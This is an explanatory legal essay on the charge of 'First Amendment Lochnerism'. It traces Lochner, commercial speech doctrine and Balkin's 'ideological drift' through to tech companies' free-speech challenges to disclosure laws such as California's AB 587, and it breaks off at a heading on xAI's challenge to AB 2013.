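# First Amendment Lochnerism and Industry Free-Speech Challenges to AI Laws

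## Lochner v. New York and Balkin's account of ideological drift

Critics who accuse American courts of First Amendment Lochnerism say that judges now use the amendment's protection of free speech to strike down ordinary business regulation. The term comes from *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of "liberty of contract". "Lochnerism" on its own means judges striking down economic regulation by reading their own economic views into the Constitution, which is the fault critics see in *Lochner*.

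Companies that develop AI systems or run online platforms have sued to stop state laws that require them to publish information and laws that restrict what their systems produce, arguing that these laws abridge their freedom of speech. Radicals and dissenters once made arguments of this kind. In 1990, the legal scholar Jack Balkin called this kind of change "ideological drift". His account is easiest to understand after the history it draws on.

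### The bakers' case

New York's labor law forbade bakery employees to work more than ten hours a day or sixty hours a week. Joseph Lochner ran a bakery in Utica. A county court convicted him, for the second time, of letting an employee work longer, and fined him $50. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by a vote of five to four.

Justice Rufus Peckham wrote for the majority. The Fourteenth Amendment bars a state from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and Peckham read "liberty" to include a right to buy and sell labor. He accepted that states could limit this right under the "police power", their general authority to protect safety, health, morals and welfare, but he held that the bakery law fell outside that power. He quickly rejected it as a labor law, reasoning that bakers could look after themselves and were "in no sense wards of the State".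 He also rejected it as a health law, because he thought baking was less healthy than some trades but much healthier than others. If a little unhealthiness were enough to justify such a law, he wrote, a legislature could also limit the hours of printers, bank clerks and lawyers.

Peckham denied that he was substituting the Court's judgment for the legislature's, but Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, thought he was. Harlan quoted writers on flour dust, heat and night work, one of whom reported that bakers seldom lived past fifty. Harlan argued that judges had to let the law stand if the question left "room for debate and for an honest difference of opinion", even if those writers were wrong.

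In a separate and much shorter dissent, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes criticized the majority's laissez-faire economics, the view that government should leave markets alone. "The Fourteenth Amendment," he wrote, "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics," a well-known book defending laissez-faire. Holmes wrote that a constitution is for people of fundamentally different views, and that a majority may put its economic opinions into law even if judges find them foolish.

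Lochner still has defenders. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, points out in *Lochner v. New York (1905)* that the hours limit did not cover pie bakeries, hotel kitchens or clubs. The firm thinks that large factory bakeries and their unionized workers lobbied for the law to hold back recent immigrants, who had no machines and worked longer hours to compensate. Defenders also cite *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917). Teaching American History's *Lochner v. New York* describes how the Court used liberty of contract in that case against a Louisville ordinance that stopped white owners from selling property to black buyers on mostly white blocks. These are fair reminders that the doctrine did not always help the strong against the weak, but they don't rebut Harlan's view, because he would have left even a badly motivated hours law for voters to repeal.

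### The change of 1937

The Court never applied liberty of contract consistently. It upheld an eight-hour day for miners in 1898, and Kutler notes in *West Coast Hotel Company v. Parrish* that it approved other limits on hours in 1908 and 1917. But it struck down a minimum wage for women in the District of Columbia in 1923 and a similar New York law in 1936.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed itself a year later in *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937). Elsie Parrish, a hotel chambermaid in Washington State, had sued for the difference between her pay and the state minimum for women, which was $14.50 for a 48-hour week. She won by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes observed that the Constitution "does not speak of freedom of contract" but of liberty, which any society may reasonably regulate. He added that employers and workers do not bargain as equals, and that taxpayers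 had to make up what underpaid workers lost, which he called "a subsidy for unconscionable employers". On that view, a state without a minimum wage still intervenes in the bargain between hotel and chambermaid, because its relief payments help keep the hotel's wages low.

Hughes wrote that even if the wisdom of the policy was debatable, "the legislature is entitled to its judgment". Harlan had taken this position in 1905, and a majority now accepted it. Hughes formally overruled only the 1923 decision, but the Center for the Study of Federalism's *West Coast Hotel Corp. v. Parrish* treats his opinion as a total repudiation of Lochner, as do most lawyers.

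The reason the Court changed course is less clear. Hughes pointed to the Depression. Kutler connects the decision with President Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Court, which lost much of its purpose once the justices began to uphold such laws. But the justices heard Parrish's case in December 1936, and Roosevelt announced the plan only in February 1937, so fear of the plan is at best part of the explanation.

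The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) showed how far the new deference went. An Oklahoma law stopped opticians from putting a customer's old lenses into new frames without a prescription. Writing for a unanimous Court, Justice William O. Douglas conceded that the law might be "a needless, wasteful requirement in many cases", but upheld it because the legislature might have thought that prescriptions were needed often enough, or that more eye examinations would catch more disease. Nobody had to show that the legislators had actually reasoned this way. Quoting an earlier chief justice, Douglas wrote that people who dislike such a law "must resort to the polls, not to the courts".

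### Three levels of review

The test in *Lee Optical* is rational basis review, the lenient test for ordinary economic laws, which stand if they are reasonably related to a legitimate aim. Laws about speech often get much closer review, partly because the remedy Douglas advised depends on speech. Voters can repeal a bad hours law only if they can hear and repeat the case against it, so a law that silences critics damages that remedy. In a 1938 footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products*, Justice Harlan Fiske Stone had suggested that courts might presume less in a law's favor when it restricts the political process or conflicts with a specific prohibition in the Bill of Rights. The First Amendment contains such a prohibition for freedom of speech, but no similar text protects liberty of contract.

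There are three main levels, and a single policy can pass through all of them. Suppose a state wants people to use less electricity.

It could raise the price. That is an economic law, and a court would apply rational basis review.

A state could leave the price of electricity alone and forbid the electric company to run advertisements that encourage people to use more power. This ban would restrict commercial speech, meaning speech that advertises or proposes a sale. A court would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show a substantial public interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest.

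Or the state could forbid the company to argue in public for nuclear power, on the theory that such talk makes people careless about saving energy. That law would restrict comment on a public issue, so a court would apply strict scrutiny. The law would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard.

The ban on nuclear advocacy is "content-based" because it applies to speech based on its subject or message. A limit on the size of all leaflets sent with electricity bills would not be content-based. Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, since a government that singles out subjects or messages may be trying to win an argument by silencing the other side. The advertising ban also singles out a message, but it gets only intermediate scrutiny because of a compromise that the Court took almost forty years to reach.

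### How advertising came under the First Amendment

The Court at first gave advertising no First Amendment protection. In *Valentine v. Chrestensen* (1942), it ruled against a man who wanted to hand out advertisements for his submarine exhibit despite New York's ban on commercial handbills in the streets. It declared that the Constitution did not restrain government "as respects purely commercial advertising". Amanda Shanor's *The New Lochner* (2016) places the ruling within the Court's turn away from *Lochner*. The timing supports this, since the Court had decided *Parrish* only five years earlier. Justices who had just stopped second-guessing economic laws had little reason to start again with laws on advertising. In *Lee Optical*, the Court likewise upheld the Oklahoma law's ban on advertising eyeglass frames, treating it as one more business rule.

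Earl Maltz's *The Strange Career of Commercial Speech* (2003) gives two reasons why this had begun to look wrong by the 1970s. People had come to suspect that professions used advertising bans to protect themselves from competition, and the Court's liberal justices had grown hostile to excluding whole categories of speech from First Amendment protection.

Both concerns arose in challenges to a Virginia law that forbade pharmacists to advertise prescription drug prices. Pharmacists had already challenged the law and lost, in part because a lower court saw their interest as merely commercial. Consumers then sued and won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Va. Pharmacy Bd. v. Va. Consumer Council* (1976), usually called *Virginia Board of Pharmacy*. Justice Harry Blackmun asked whether a pharmacist's simple offer to sell a certain drug at a certain price lay wholly outside the First Amendment. He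 held that it did not, mostly because of the interests of the people who would hear it. Prices varied strikingly from shop to shop, and old people, who spent more than twice as much on drugs as the average person, were the least able to visit different pharmacies to compare them. Blackmun wrote that a consumer's interest in such information could be keener than any interest in "the day's most urgent political debate".

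He also argued that private decisions direct most resources in a mostly free-enterprise economy, and that the public has an interest in those decisions being well informed. Justice William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, saw a resemblance to Lochner. Rehnquist wrote that nothing in the Constitution requires a legislature "to hew to the teachings of Adam Smith", a passage that Maltz compares with Holmes's line about Spencer.

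Four years later, in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court set out the test that courts still use for restrictions on advertising. During the 1973 fuel shortage, New York's utility regulator had ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted electricity use, and it kept the ban after the shortage eased. Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion set out four steps. A court first asks whether the advertisement concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. If it fails either condition, it has no protection. The court then asks whether the government's interest is substantial, whether the restriction directly advances that interest, and whether the restriction is more extensive than necessary.

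The advertising ban in *Central Hudson* failed only the last part of the Court's test. The advertisements were lawful and honest. Saving energy was clearly a substantial interest, and the ban served it directly, since the company would hardly have fought for advertising that did not raise sales. But the ban also covered advertisements for heat pumps and other equipment that might save energy, and the regulator had not shown that a narrower rule would fail. Justice Powell suggested that the regulator could instead require advertisements to include information about efficiency and cost. The Court later applied a lenient test, known as *Zauderer* review, to requirements of that kind.

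Powell also explained why advertising gets less protection than political speech even when a law targets its content. Sellers know their products and can check whether their claims are true. They also have a profit motive, so a rule that goes slightly too far is unlikely to stop them from advertising.

Rehnquist dissented again, and this time he named Lochner. He wrote that by labeling economic regulation a restraint on free speech, the majority had "gone far to resurrect the discredited doctrine of cases such as Lochner". Two law professors, Thomas Jackson and John Jeffries, had compared commercial speech doctrine with the old economic cases a year earlier, but now a justice was making the comparison. Rehnquist doubted that anyone would have questioned New York's power to raise the price of electricity or restrict its production, and he saw almost no constitutional difference between those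 measures and a ban on advertisements. He was most troubled by the last step of the test, which lets judges decide whether a legislature could have chosen a better means.

Blackmun drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He wrote that if New York thought people overused air conditioning, it should openly ban air conditioning or regulate thermostats. He called keeping customers ignorant "a covert attempt by the State to manipulate the choices of its citizens" and therefore wanted a stricter test than Powell's.

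Blackmun has the stronger argument on the facts of *Central Hudson*. The *Lochner* majority barred New York from limiting bakers' hours. After *Central Hudson*, the state could still save as much electricity as it liked through pricing or rationing, and it lost only the option of doing so by banning promotional advertising. Rehnquist's worry about the last step still holds, though, and it is more serious when a law regulates information itself, because the state may then have no direct measure to use instead.

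### Balkin and ideological drift

Balkin, who later joined Yale Law School, discussed the larger pattern in *Some Realism About Pluralism* (1990). The article was prompted by a dispute in Kansas City, Missouri, where the cable television operator had to keep a public access channel for residents' own programs. When the Ku Klux Klan asked for time on it, the city council voted to let the operator drop the channel. Civil libertarians defended the Klan on principle, but many of their usual allies, who had fought racism for decades, wanted the Klan off the air.

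Balkin calls what had happened to the free-speech argument ideological drift. A legal or political idea drifts when its political effect changes, often from radical to conservative, as the people who rely on it and the institutions around it change. This can happen without anyone altering the idea or using it dishonestly.

Balkin's main parallel is laissez-faire, which was a liberal argument before the Civil War. At the time, legislatures granted monopolies and special charters to people with connections, and demanding that government stay out of the economy meant demanding an end to those favors. By the 1890s, when there were large industrial corporations and a labor movement, the same demand protected employers from unions and from laws on hours and wages. It had become a conservative argument by the time the Court decided Lochner.

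Balkin thought free speech was following a similar path. Socialists, pacifists and union organizers most needed the First Amendment in the early twentieth century, as civil rights marchers did later. Their lawyers learned to argue in absolute terms that the government must not weigh the worth of speech against its harm, or consider who is speaking, because officials with that power would use it against people they dislike. Anyone can make this argument, and Balkin predicted that business and other conservative interests would adopt it to defend property and existing arrangements.

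Events since then mostly support Balkin's account, and Rehnquist is the best example. By Maltz's account, Rehnquist, who had warned of a new Lochner in 1980, voted in 1995 to strike down a federal ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels. In 2001 he cast a critical vote against Massachusetts limits on tobacco advertising near schools. By then the Court's liberals, whose predecessors had brought advertising under the First Amendment, generally opposed any further protection for it. Later cases such as *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) led Shanor and another legal scholar, Tim Wu, to use the Lochner comparison to argue against the newer doctrine.

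Balkin borrowed another argument from the legal realists, scholars of the early twentieth century who argued that law cannot protect one party's right without limiting someone else's. If an employer has a legal right to set any wage, the worker has no legal protection against a low one. Hughes had made a similar argument in 1937 when he called low wages a subsidy. In Kansas City, giving the Klan airtime meant overriding the cable operator's control of its own system, while respecting that control meant leaving the Klan and every other resident without a channel, so neither choice simply increased free speech.

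The realist point is sound, and it rules out the argument that a court which sides with the speaker has merely kept government out of the matter. But it does not determine which side the court should take. It applies equally to a pamphleteer and a tobacco company, so it cannot by itself show that business speech deserves less protection than political speech.

Balkin expected the drift to stay incomplete, and he did not call for a total transformation of First Amendment doctrine. Maltz's evidence is consistent with this, since the realignment he describes has an exception. Conservative justices remained skeptical of free-speech claims by lawyers who wanted to advertise, while liberal justices remained sympathetic to them. Dissenters also still need the First Amendment, and a doctrine that let officials discount speakers they thought too powerful would be dangerous because officials could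 apply it to a union or a newspaper.

A doctrine isn't wrong just because it now helps different people. If it was right to protect a socialist's leaflet, that protection did not become a mistake when a Klan lawyer cited the case. Likewise, whether liberty of contract was right does not depend on whether it helped black home buyers in Louisville, as it did in 1917, or hurt women on low wages, as it did in 1923. Someone who judges a rule only by who currently benefits will have to change sides whenever the beneficiaries change. Maltz accuses both wings of the Court of doing roughly this.

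Drift is still a good reason to check why a court adopted a rule and whether that reason covers the new case. In the Virginia pharmacy case, the justices said they were protecting price advertising for the sake of customers who wanted to read it. That reason fits well when a company wants to tell buyers something true about its product, but a company that invokes the First Amendment to keep a fact from its buyers needs a different one.

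## The "new Lochner" argument and the objections to it

### Sorrell v. IMS Health

Pharmacies keep a record of every prescription they fill, including the drug, the dose and the doctor who ordered it. In the early 2000s, chain pharmacies were selling these records to data companies such as IMS Health, which encrypted patients' names and built profiles of what each doctor prescribed. Drug companies bought the profiles to help their sales representatives decide which doctors to target. Most doctors didn't know about this, and many objected when they found out. State officials also argued that the practice raised the cost of public health insurance by encouraging doctors to prescribe more expensive drugs.

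Vermont responded in 2007 with a law that barred pharmacies from selling records that identified a doctor, and drug companies from using those records for marketing, unless the doctor consented. The law made exceptions for health research, education and law enforcement. Wu (2019), in *Beyond First Amendment Lochnerism*, notes that legislators added exceptions in response to industry groups, universities and the American Medical Association, which had stressed the benefits of sharing the data.

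In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three because of those exceptions. Justice Anthony Kennedy pointed out that a researcher could obtain records that a drug company could not use to sell drugs. The law therefore burdened one kind of message, marketing, from one kind of speaker. Vermont's legislators had also written in their findings that the goals of drug marketing often conflicted with the state's. Kennedy concluded that Vermont had burdened speech "that it found too persuasive". He saw a strong argument that the records were speech, but thought the law would fail even if they were only a commodity. He did not choose between the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* and a stricter one, because he thought Vermont lost under either.

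Justice Stephen Breyer, joined in dissent by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, saw the law as ordinary economic regulation. He argued that regulators always distinguish between firms and between uses, so the majority had at best opened "a Pandora's Box" of challenges to routine rules. At worst, he wrote, it had revived *Lochner*'s threat of judges deciding economic policy in place of legislatures. Kennedy replied that the Constitution does not enact Spencer's *Social Statics* but "does enact the First Amendment".

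Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, took the case to a wider public in *The Right to Evade Regulation, Remain Unaccountable, and Mock Democracy* (2013). He stressed that by late 2010 three states had passed such laws and 26 more were considering them. The states could have kept debating the policy one by one, but IMS Health went to court. Wu contrasted the company with the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose children a Pennsylvania school board expelled in the 1930s for refusing to say the Pledge of Allegiance. The Witnesses were a small, hated group with no real hope of help from politicians. Drug companies, oil companies and Verizon lobby heavily, and when they lose, they use the First Amendment to get what Wu called "a second bite at the apple".

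Floyd Abrams, who defended *The New York Times* in the Pentagon Papers case and later represented Standard & Poor's, told Wu that it doesn't matter who is speaking. *In Attack On Commercial Speech, Law Professor Sadly Supports Selective Rights* (Samp, 2013) made a similar complaint on the website of the Washington Legal Foundation, which often files briefs on the side of business.

Wu is right that IMS Health had other ways to defend itself, but this does not settle whether Vermont restricted speech. The state's findings suggest it wanted drug salespeople to persuade fewer doctors, which is a questionable aim under the First Amendment. Vermont's best answer is that it left the choice to the listeners, since any doctor who wanted a better-informed sales pitch could consent to one.

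### Whether speech protection has a stopping point

Shanor's *The New Lochner* turned the comparison into a full argument. It starts from the fact that people do almost everything in commerce with words. A car buyer talks to a dealer, agrees on a price and signs a contract. Tax returns, fraud, price-fixing and insider tips also consist of words. Shanor argues that if the First Amendment protects all of this simply because it is speech, nearly every economic law needs a special justification, and self-government becomes impossible.

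One objection is that courts do limit free-speech challenges to business regulation. Ohio required a license for anyone who publicly offered to buy precious metals. In *Liberty Coins v. Goodman*, gold and silver dealers argued that the law applied to them only because of what they told customers. A district judge thought they would probably win. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in 2014 and applied rational basis review because it saw licensing as a rule about business activity. Some cases are so clear that nobody raises a free-speech defense, as when a surgeon negligently advises an amputation.

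French (2019) makes a general form of the objection in *This Isn't Lochner, It's the First Amendment*, arguing that the First Amendment reaches only "pure speech" and so cannot replace liberty of contract. But Begakis (2017), a supporter of economic liberty, argues in *Rediscovering Liberty of Contract* that forming a contract is itself a form of speech, and that the First Amendment therefore protects it. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in 1997 when it struck down a California county's ban on gun sales at its fairgrounds, on the ground that an offer to sell is commercial speech.

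Shanor concedes that complete deregulation is "highly unlikely" and expects companies to use the First Amendment mainly against especially controversial rules. She answers the objection by arguing that courts stop extending First Amendment protection at different points, without a principle that explains why. For example, in 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down Washington's licensing requirement for tour guides, while the Fifth Circuit upheld the one in New Orleans. The Supreme Court declined to resolve the disagreement.

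Shanor shows convincingly that "speech is speech", a slogan of some business advocates, cannot be the rule, but not that a court that protects truthful advertising must eventually protect everything else. Many legal categories work well enough despite unclear boundaries. The drawback is that a state may not learn whether it can license tour guides until somebody sues.

### When a business rule is content-based

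Shanor next turns to the test for content-based laws. Kennedy wrote in *Sorrell* that finding a law content-based is ordinarily "all but dispositive," meaning that the law will almost certainly be struck down. Yet rules on commercial speech nearly always depend on content. A nutrition label must carry particular facts, and fraud laws punish statements because they are false.

*Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) made the problem worse. An Arizona town let people put up large political signs for months but allowed a church only small signs directing people to its services, and only for a few hours. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down the rules. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic, even if the government's motive is harmless.

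Business lawyers soon argued that *Reed* required strict scrutiny for all rules on commercial speech. Theodore Olson made this argument for the wireless industry in its challenge to a Berkeley, California, rule requiring cell phone shops to give customers a notice about radiation. The judge answered, "It can't be the law," because every disclosure requirement would then face strict scrutiny. Shanor also found it implausible that the Court had silently overruled *Central Hudson* in a case about an Arizona sign ordinance, but she thought the two lines of cases were diverging.

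Later rulings have mostly confirmed her doubts about the business lawyers' reading. In 2017 the full Ninth Circuit held in *Retail Digital Network v. Prieto* that *Central Hudson* still applied after *Sorrell*. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down an exception that let debt collectors make automated calls about money owed to the government, because the exception favored speech on one topic. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in the lead opinion that the ruling was not meant to affect ordinary economic regulation.

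The Court narrowed *Reed* in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin allowed businesses to put digital displays on signs at their own premises, but not on billboards that advertised something elsewhere. The Fifth Circuit had found this rule content-based because an official had to read a sign to know which kind it was. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the rule depended on where a sign stood in relation to the thing it advertised, and that having to read the sign to find this out did not make the rule content-based. Thomas dissented, arguing that the majority had abandoned the clear rule in *Reed*.

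*City of Austin* does less to protect rules about labels and warnings. Such rules depend on topic under any definition, so they remain safe only while courts keep a separate, more lenient test for commercial speech. Shanor's warning was therefore too pessimistic about *Reed*, but it still applies if the Court drops that test, as Thomas has long urged.

### Judges in place of legislatures

Shanor mainly argues that the new cases repeat the wrong that critics see in *Lochner*. In both periods, she says, courts set business freedom against government efforts to shape people's choices, and made themselves the final judges of economic policy. Wu cites a 2012 decision in which Judge Janice Rogers Brown of the D.C. Circuit threw out graphic warnings on cigarette packs, partly because the government had not shown that they would reduce smoking. Courts demand no such proof under rational basis review,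 and Wu argues that a judge who demands it can strike down laws almost at will. The full D.C. Circuit overruled part of Brown's decision two years later.

Kennedy made the best-known objection to this charge in his reply to Breyer, arguing that the Constitution names free speech but not liberty of contract. On this view, a judge who enforces a right in the text is following the Constitution, even when the result suits business. Shanor answers that the text does little to restrain judges, because so much of human life involves speech. A judge with strong views on markets can find a speech issue in almost any regulation.

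The First Amendment's text justifies closer review of laws that really restrict speech, but it doesn't settle whether a pharmacy's sales records are speech or how much protection an advertisement should get. The Court gave advertising no protection from 1942 until the 1970s and has given it considerable protection since, though the text did not change.

*Commercial Speech and the Values of Free Expression*, a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws a more useful distinction. *Lochner* and the cases that followed it protected commercial conduct, such as selling products and paying workers, whereas advertising gives people truthful and possibly valuable information. On this view, the consumers in the Virginia pharmacy case had a good claim because the state was keeping price information from them, but the Ohio coin dealers had a poor one because a license requirement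 doesn't keep information from anyone.

*Sorrell* is harder to classify because IMS Health was selling a product, but its buyers used it to decide what to say to doctors. Young's *Sorrell v. IMS Health and the End of the Constitutional Double Standard* describes the "double standard" by which the Court has since protected personal rights such as free speech much more than economic ones. That division is difficult to maintain when the product being sold is information.

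### Coates's count of business victories

In a 2015 article, John Coates, a Harvard law professor whose work both Shanor and Wu cite, sorted First Amendment decisions of the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts by who stood to benefit from the free-speech claim. He found that nearly half of the challenges now benefited businesses and trade groups rather than individuals or other organizations. That share had grown since the Supreme Court began to protect advertising and corporate political spending in the 1970s.

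Shanor concludes that businesses are displacing individuals as the beneficiaries of the First Amendment. "Displacing" is a strong word for a change in each group's share of victories, since businesses' share could grow without individuals winning any fewer cases. Individuals may also have less need to sue because earlier dissidents won. For example, a city is less likely to arrest people for handing out leaflets if it knows that it legally cannot.

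Such a count also treats every case as equal and can miss people who benefit without being in court, such as customers who learn a price from an advertisement. It does not show whether the laws that businesses challenged were good. Most importantly, it cannot show whether the increase occurred because companies became more aggressive or because governments passed more laws about information, though Shanor thinks both happened.

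### Why the conflict grew

Part of Shanor's explanation is a campaign by business. In August 1971, shortly before he joined the Supreme Court, Lewis Powell wrote a memorandum for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. He warned that the economic system was under attack and suggested that the courts might be "the most important instrument for social, economic and political change". After the memorandum leaked to the press, the Chamber distributed it widely. The Chamber's membership doubled between 1974 and 1980, and it set up a litigation center that has pressed for stronger protection of commercial speech. Powell later wrote the opinion in *Central Hudson*.

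Shanor admits that it is hard to prove how much the business campaign of the 1970s changed the law, and some of her own evidence points to consumer advocates as well. Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded, brought the Virginia pharmacy case. A due process attack on pharmacy rules had failed in 1973, when the Court "emphatically" refused to return to the era of *Lochner*, and the First Amendment was the main route left. The rejection of *Lochner* therefore helped push consumer advocates toward the argument that companies now use. Kessler adds in *The Early Years of First Amendment Lochnerism* (2016) that people have long worried about free-speech law eroding economic regulation, so the business campaign can't be the whole explanation.

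The other part of the explanation is that governments now often require a warning or a report where they might once have imposed a ban. Since 1993, presidential orders have required federal agencies to consider giving the public information as an alternative to direct regulation. Sometimes a ban is impractical. For example, the United States could not easily stop armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo from selling minerals, so Congress required companies to report whether their products contained minerals from the region.

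Industry encouraged this shift in some cases. Tobacco companies fought direct control of their products for decades while accepting compromises on warning labels. They later challenged new warnings as compelled speech. If such challenges succeed, Shanor expects some governments to go back to bans and others to do nothing because they lack the votes for a ban.

This second cause seems stronger, because it would produce more speech cases even if companies and judges had not changed. It also weakens the suggestion that companies raise free speech only as a pretext, since a company that objects to a law that regulates through words will naturally make an argument about speech.

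### How the new Lochner differs from the old

Shanor thinks the new doctrine could be more powerful than the old one, because every contract involves speech, and so does much that has nothing to do with contracts. She also relies on the legal historian Victoria Nourse, who found that *Lochner*-era judges did not treat liberty of contract as a right that defeats nearly every public interest. Modern courts do treat some speech rights that way. This point is weaker for advertising, because courts still apply only intermediate scrutiny to it.

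The litigants' aims have changed too. Employers in 1905 wanted to keep government out of matters it had mostly left alone. Companies today want to cut back the regulation that agencies already impose on almost every industry. They also depend on government for things like property rights, so they would not want to eliminate it entirely. A free-speech claim lets them choose which rules to attack without defending laissez-faire as a whole.

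Shanor argues that judges in the *Lochner* era treated the existing distribution of property and bargaining power as natural, when it depended on law. Today, she says, judges instead treat "speech" as a natural category, though whether an act counts as speech for constitutional purposes depends on its social setting. This difference makes the new doctrine easier to accept. Chief Justice John Roberts joined the majority in *Sorrell*, and four years later he condemned *Lochner* at length in his dissent from the Court's same-sex marriage ruling. Liberals who remember the First Amendment protecting war protesters can also support the new doctrine, and for now the American Civil Liberties Union and the Chamber of Commerce both favor strong speech rights.

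### Two other ways to frame the problem

In *The Search for an Egalitarian First Amendment* (2018), Kessler and Pozen find a few recurring themes in efforts to make free-speech law more egalitarian. Some reformers want courts to enforce the First Amendment less widely or less strictly, and Shanor fits mainly in this group. Others ask courts to weigh the speech interests on each side of a dispute, or to consider whether the whole system of public expression is open and of good quality.

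Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, takes the latter approach in *The First Amendment's Real Lochner Problem* (2020). She thinks courts revive *Lochner* by treating free speech only as a limit on government, and doubts that they do so by protecting advertisers and corporations. The *Lochner* majority assumed that bakers were free as long as the state left them alone, whatever power their employers had over them. A court makes a similar assumption if it protects a cable company from a public access rule and ignores the residents who lose their channel. Lakier wants courts to treat free speech as a positive right that government may sometimes have to secure, and that belongs to listeners as well as speakers.

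Lakier's account avoids a problem in Shanor's because it does not depend on a clear border between commercial and other speech. But it would give judges the difficult task of deciding whose speech matters more when a law helps some speakers and burdens others. Rehnquist complained in *Central Hudson* that judges already had too much room to second-guess legislatures, and Lakier's approach could give them more.

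Wu later proposed, in *Beyond First Amendment Lochnerism*, that judges look at the politics behind a law before striking it down. They should be most willing to intervene when a law censors political ideas or burdens a despised or poorly represented group. They should hold back when well-represented parties have fought out an issue fairly and the loser wants a court to reverse the result. For art, advertising and other speech in between, courts could still rely on the liberty of speakers or the interests of listeners.

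By this standard Vermont should have won. Legislators in 29 states had introduced bills like Vermont's law, and the industry had stopped or delayed most of them and lost in three states.

Wu also compares two pornography cases that arose from the same 1996 federal law. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court struck down a requirement to put indecent material on the internet behind age checks. Wu approves because the rule could have silenced many people who had no part in the debate, including those running scientific and educational sites. In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), the Court struck down a rule requiring adult cable channels to fully block their signal to non-subscribing homes. Wu thinks this was a mistake because the industry had argued its case in Congress and the rule was a compromise that left the channels on the air.

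He anticipates the objection that companies might stay out of politics to protect their later claims in court. He replies that it is fair to ask powerful groups to choose between lobbying and suing. He also responds to the worry that judges cannot assess a political process, arguing that they already do this when they review the procedures of government agencies.

That last answer is not very convincing. An agency has to follow written procedures, and a judge can check whether it did. No similar rules define a fair fight in a legislature. A strong lobby, such as a newspaper chain, can also lose to a law that really does suppress speech. Wu would still protect the newspapers if the law restricted political speech, but a judge would then have to decide which speech is political, and a test of process was supposed to make that kind of value judgment less important.

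## Lawsuits against laws that require AI companies and platforms to disclose

Disclosure laws are the central test of the charge of First Amendment Lochnerism. Shanor considers them light regulation because a company that publishes the required facts can keep selling its product. But they also make the company speak, which a wage law does not. Critics can therefore argue that courts are striking down some of the mildest rules a legislature can write, and a company can respond that it is defending its freedom to decide what to say.

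### Zauderer and NIFLA

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and Ohio disciplined him for the omission. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. It reasoned that advertising deserves protection mainly because it informs customers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in leaving a fact out.

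Under *Zauderer* review, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. The requirement must be reasonably related to a substantial public interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold's *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026), most disclosure laws survive this test when courts apply it.

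The Court narrowed the *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled 5–4 against the state. Justice Thomas wrote that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". He added that the Court did not question familiar health and safety warnings.

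Justice Breyer dissented, raising *Lochner* as he had in *Sorrell*, and warned that the majority had invited challenges to much ordinary regulation.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has since given "controversial" a broad meaning. In 2019 it upheld Berkeley's cell phone notice because the city had not made retailers take sides in "a heated political controversy". But Sokhansanj and Arnold describe later rulings against cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, in which judges found a controversy because scientists disagreed about the risk. Unlike a pregnancy center that objects to abortion, a weedkiller company has no reason of conscience to stay silent, but it does have a reasonable complaint if the warning is probably wrong, because a false warning doesn't inform customers.

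### Reports on content moderation

California's AB 587 required large social media companies to send the state reports on how they moderate what users post. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* lists the categories the reports had to address: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. Companies had to explain how their terms of service defined each category and give statistics on posts they flagged.

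X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued to block AB 587. A district judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Judge Milan Smith's opinion accepted that a state might require a platform to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies. AB 587 went further because it required a company to describe its practices in the state's categories, and so to reveal its views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The court held that the required reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting provisions would probably fail. A judgment in February 2025 declared those provisions unconstitutional, as the conservative group MRC Free Speech America reported in *Elon Musk's X Lands Big First Amendment Win* (2025).

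A platform might ban slurs. Publishing that rule tells users what will happen to their posts. But if the platform must also report to a state official how it defines racism, it has to either take a position on a disputed word or admit that it has none. An official who dislikes the answer can then press the company to change it.

FIRE's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2024) and EFF's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2024) both supported X Corp. Neither civil-liberties group represents the industry, so it is hard to describe the case as only business resisting regulation. AB 587 didn't tell X Corp. what to remove, but a state that can demand regular explanations about hate speech has some influence over how a platform handles it.

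### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

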